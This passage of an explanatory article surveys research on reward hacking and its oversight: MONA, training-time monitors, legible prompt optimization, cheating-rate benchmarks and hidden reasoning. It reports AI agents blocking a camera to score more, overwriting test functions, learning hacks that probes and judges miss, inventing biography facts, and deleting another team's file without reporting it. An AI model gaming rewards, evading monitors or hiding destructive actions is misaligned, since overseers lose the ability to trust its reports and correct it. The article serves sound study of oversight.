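The other main experiment used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected this. If the agent first blocked the camera with a box, it could push both boxes in. Each box added 1 point and each step subtracted 0.01, so the second box could make up for 100 extra steps, twice the game's 50-step limit.

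*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the data from the neural-network version. After ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5% of games and did what the designers wanted in 7.7%. With MONA, it hacked in 0.0% and did what they wanted in 99.9%. The approval in this comparison was perfect because the researchers calculated it from a policy that already behaved as intended.

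Farquhar and colleagues also made the approval less accurate and let the agent take account of rewards several steps ahead. With noisy approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but when it looked too far ahead it began to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, there was a safe range in between. The researchers could find that range easily on a grid where they could see the hack, but an overseer who couldn't see it would find this harder.

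### Why approval must not depend on the outcome

The overseer's approval has to be a prediction based on whether the plan seems good. If the overseer waits to see how the task turns out and then approves every step that led to a high score, the approval includes the later rewards, and the AI has the same incentive to hack as before.

In the safest version, the overseer approves only steps that they would know how to follow up. This is very restrictive, because people can recognise many good plans that they couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful a step will be to the AI, without seeing what the AI does next. The overseer could also ask a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, but that predictor may be forecasting only a high score rather than real success.

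Basing approval on simulated outcomes can cause the same problem as basing it on real ones. In an experiment with invented loan applications, MONA stopped a model from secretly using applicants' nationality, but the behaviour returned when approval depended on simulated decisions.

This rule applies to the training signal, so an overseer can still measure results after training to decide whether to use the system, as the researchers did with their hidden tests. But if the overseer keeps retraining until a version passes, the results again influence the choice of strategy.

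### Could a MONA-trained program find Move 37?

Farquhar and colleagues say that Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, because humans didn't foresee its value. More generally, they accept that an AI trained this way won't learn very good strategies that humans can't understand.

MONA can still improve on human play. The paper proves that if the approval for each step equals the result an expert would go on to achieve from there, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. For example, a Go professional could rate the position after every legal move, and the program would learn to choose the move that led to the position rated highest. It could find moves the professional would never have thought of, as long as the professional could see a move's merit after it was played, but professionals were still unsure about Move 37 long after AlphaGo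 played it.

If KataGo supplied the approval instead, the program would probably learn many moves that surprise people. It would also learn KataGo's mistakes, including its neglect of ring-shaped groups. The overseer would recover the brilliant moves by trusting a system they can't check.

Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how harmful the exploits are and what other checks exist. In the earlier invented example, 100 discoveries and 500 exploits all score high. Suppose the overseer understands none of them, each discovery gains 1 point, and each exploit loses half a point. Adopting all 600 would lose 150 points, so it is better to give them all up. But the two independent checks left 81 discoveries and 5 exploits, and adopting those 86 would gain 78.5 points. MONA would therefore be a poor choice for Go, where winning is exactly what the designers want, and for mathematics with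 a proof checker. It makes more sense where a hidden failure would be very harmful and nobody trusts the available checks.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because better monitoring would probably be enough. Agents have become far more capable since then, so the advice may need revisiting.

In a follow-up, Heath tried replacing the camera experiment's perfect approval with approval from a trained classifier, which is closer to what a real overseer would have. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of games. An agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to hack, and this one had trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiment. As Heath acknowledges, longer training might have produced either competence or hacking, so the pilot doesn't show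 whether learned approval works.

### Monitoring an AI while it trains

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on programming problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite the function that tested its program. Without a monitor, every training run on the standard set of problems ended in hacking.

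They then penalised any solution that a monitor flagged. As monitors, they tried a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a *judge*, a larger language model that reads the solution. They set both to flag about 5% of honest solutions in a validation set. Most runs still ended in hacking, because the model learned to produce hacks that the monitors missed.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. The researchers simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true labels. These worked as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate at the start. A real monitor tends to repeat its mistakes, so a model can learn them, which it can't do with random errors.

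The rewards explain why a monitor with random errors can work. A hack earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that ran, and a flag cost 3 points. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. The model could solve about 35% of the problems honestly, so an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points. More generally, honest work pays better when the monitor's accuracy is above

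1 − q/2,

where q is the share of problems the model can solve. If it can solve half of them, 75% accuracy is enough. If it can solve only 10%, the monitor has to be right 95% of the time. Monitoring therefore has to be most accurate on the problems that are hardest for the AI, which are also the ones where a new strategy would be most valuable. When Wong and colleagues mixed in easier problems, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%.

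In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training dropped by 43%. On the same runs, the accuracy of three judges from other developers, which had played no part in the training, dropped by 30–34%. An overseer who adds a second AI judge should therefore expect its mistakes to be only partly independent of the first judge's.

Better design helped in a task where the model learned to invent facts for biographies. The original judge made no difference, but a more capable judge with a lower flagging threshold suppressed the hacking completely. The improved probe reduced it only slightly. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms, which Wong and colleagues recommend accepting during training.

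### Putting the strategy into words

Training usually stores what a model has learned in billions of numbers that people can't read. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, left those numbers unchanged and improved the model's written instructions instead:

1. The model attempts a batch of tasks with its current instructions.
2. A stronger model reads the attempts and their scores, then rewrites the instructions.
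3. If the new instructions score better on the same batch, they join a pool of candidates for further revision.

The tasks had deliberately flawed rewards. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions hinted at a wrong answer, and the model earned the reward on those questions only by giving that answer. The instructions that produced frequent hacking usually described the hack plainly. An AI monitor detected hacking more reliably from these instructions than from the step-by-step reasoning of models that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning.

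Two people labelled 120 examples each to check the AI judges used in the study. The judges agreed with them on 88% of the labels, nearly as often as the two people agreed with each other (93%). However, in most of the experiments, the researchers had also asked the model writing the instructions to look for hacks.

Once a strategy is written down, an overseer can delete part of it and see how the results change. Removing the sentences about hacking lowered the flawed score but improved performance on what the researchers wanted. An overseer could test an unfamiliar instruction the same way, given an independent measure of success.

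The method has limits. In two of the three tasks, no instructions fully matched the scores of reinforcement learning, and in rare cases the instructions encouraged a hack without stating it. All the hacks were simple enough for a model to carry out without written reasoning. AlphaGo's judgement of when to play a shoulder hit on the fifth line is probably too complex to fit into a page of advice.

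### How often AI agents cheat

Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios, with five repetitions of each variant. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

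The rates vary greatly among the 20 models tested. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
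| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates depend heavily on the tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at a cybersecurity benchmark. When the models were given no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of their passes involved it. They appeared to solve 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from the same benchmark. That figure is a percentage of all logs, not only passes, and NIST warns that its review tool may have missed cases.

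Agents' beliefs about the scoring also matter. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 33% cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted.

### Do monitors also flag good ideas?

If a monitor mistakes unfamiliar solutions for hacks, training will teach the AI to avoid unfamiliar solutions. Suppose a correct solution earns 3.5 points and being flagged deducts 3. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of correct conventional solutions, they earn 3.35 points on average. If it also wrongly flags 40% of correct but unfamiliar ones, those average only 2.3, and training will favour the conventional approach.

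Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a hack. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, labels behaviour as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. Others draw the line differently:

| | What counts as a hack | What the overseer must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Using a particular loophole in the task | The loophole |
| Biddulph and Carroll | Raising the score while lowering the true reward | How to measure the true reward |
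| AISI | Going outside the scope or breaking a rule | The scope and the rules |
| Gray Swan | Tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the goal or crossing a boundary | The purpose and the boundaries |

AISI's definition would never count a legal Go move as cheating, however strange it was. But it could miss the robot arm that flipped the Lego block, unless a rule forbade flipping. Biddulph and Carroll's definition gets both cases right, but applying it requires knowing whether the strategy achieves what people want. When the strategy is new, the overseer was hoping to learn this from the monitor.

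Published false-alarm rates mostly cover legitimate work in general. In *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026), one monitor flagged 28% of hacks and 1.1% of legitimate runs, while a stronger one flagged 53% and 6.0%. If the first monitor's rates stayed the same, about 17% of its alarms would be correct for an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs, and about 96% for an agent that cheats in 50.9% of runs. The less often an agent cheats, the more reason an overseer has to investigate an alarm before punishing the agent.

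Hidden tests can also raise false alarms. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found that some honest attempts passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, the pattern expected from a hack. The tests may also be unfair. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes giving zero reward to solutions that a judge classified as successful hacks, but also using AI judges to look for hidden tests that relied on unsupported assumptions. Without that precaution, a good solution could fail because the test writer had expected a different one.

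Measured false-alarm rates for unorthodox solutions alone are hard to find. An overseer could estimate one by collecting unusual solutions that a proof or an exact check has confirmed, mixing them with known hacks, and counting how many of each the monitor flags. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) could supply the hacks, because it plants detectable loopholes in programming tasks so that a program can identify the cheating without a human or AI judge. The confirmed solutions would be harder to collect and would come mainly from fields like mathematics where monitors are least necessary.

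### When the reasoning stays hidden

Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. That text could help an overseer understand a strange strategy, for example by showing that the model was trying to satisfy the scorer instead of doing the task. But models can do more and more without writing their reasoning down.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) concludes from tests of unreleased models that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports one of the measurements. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the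 limit for earlier models was problems that would take about 6 minutes.

A model that can do this much silently may choose an unorthodox strategy for reasons that never appear in its text. This makes an innocent-looking explanation weaker evidence that the strategy is sound, and a missing one weaker evidence that something is wrong. MONA relies less on such text because the overseer can judge the proposed step itself. The agent may also explain why the step is good, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely, since a persuasive explanation can win approval for a bad step.
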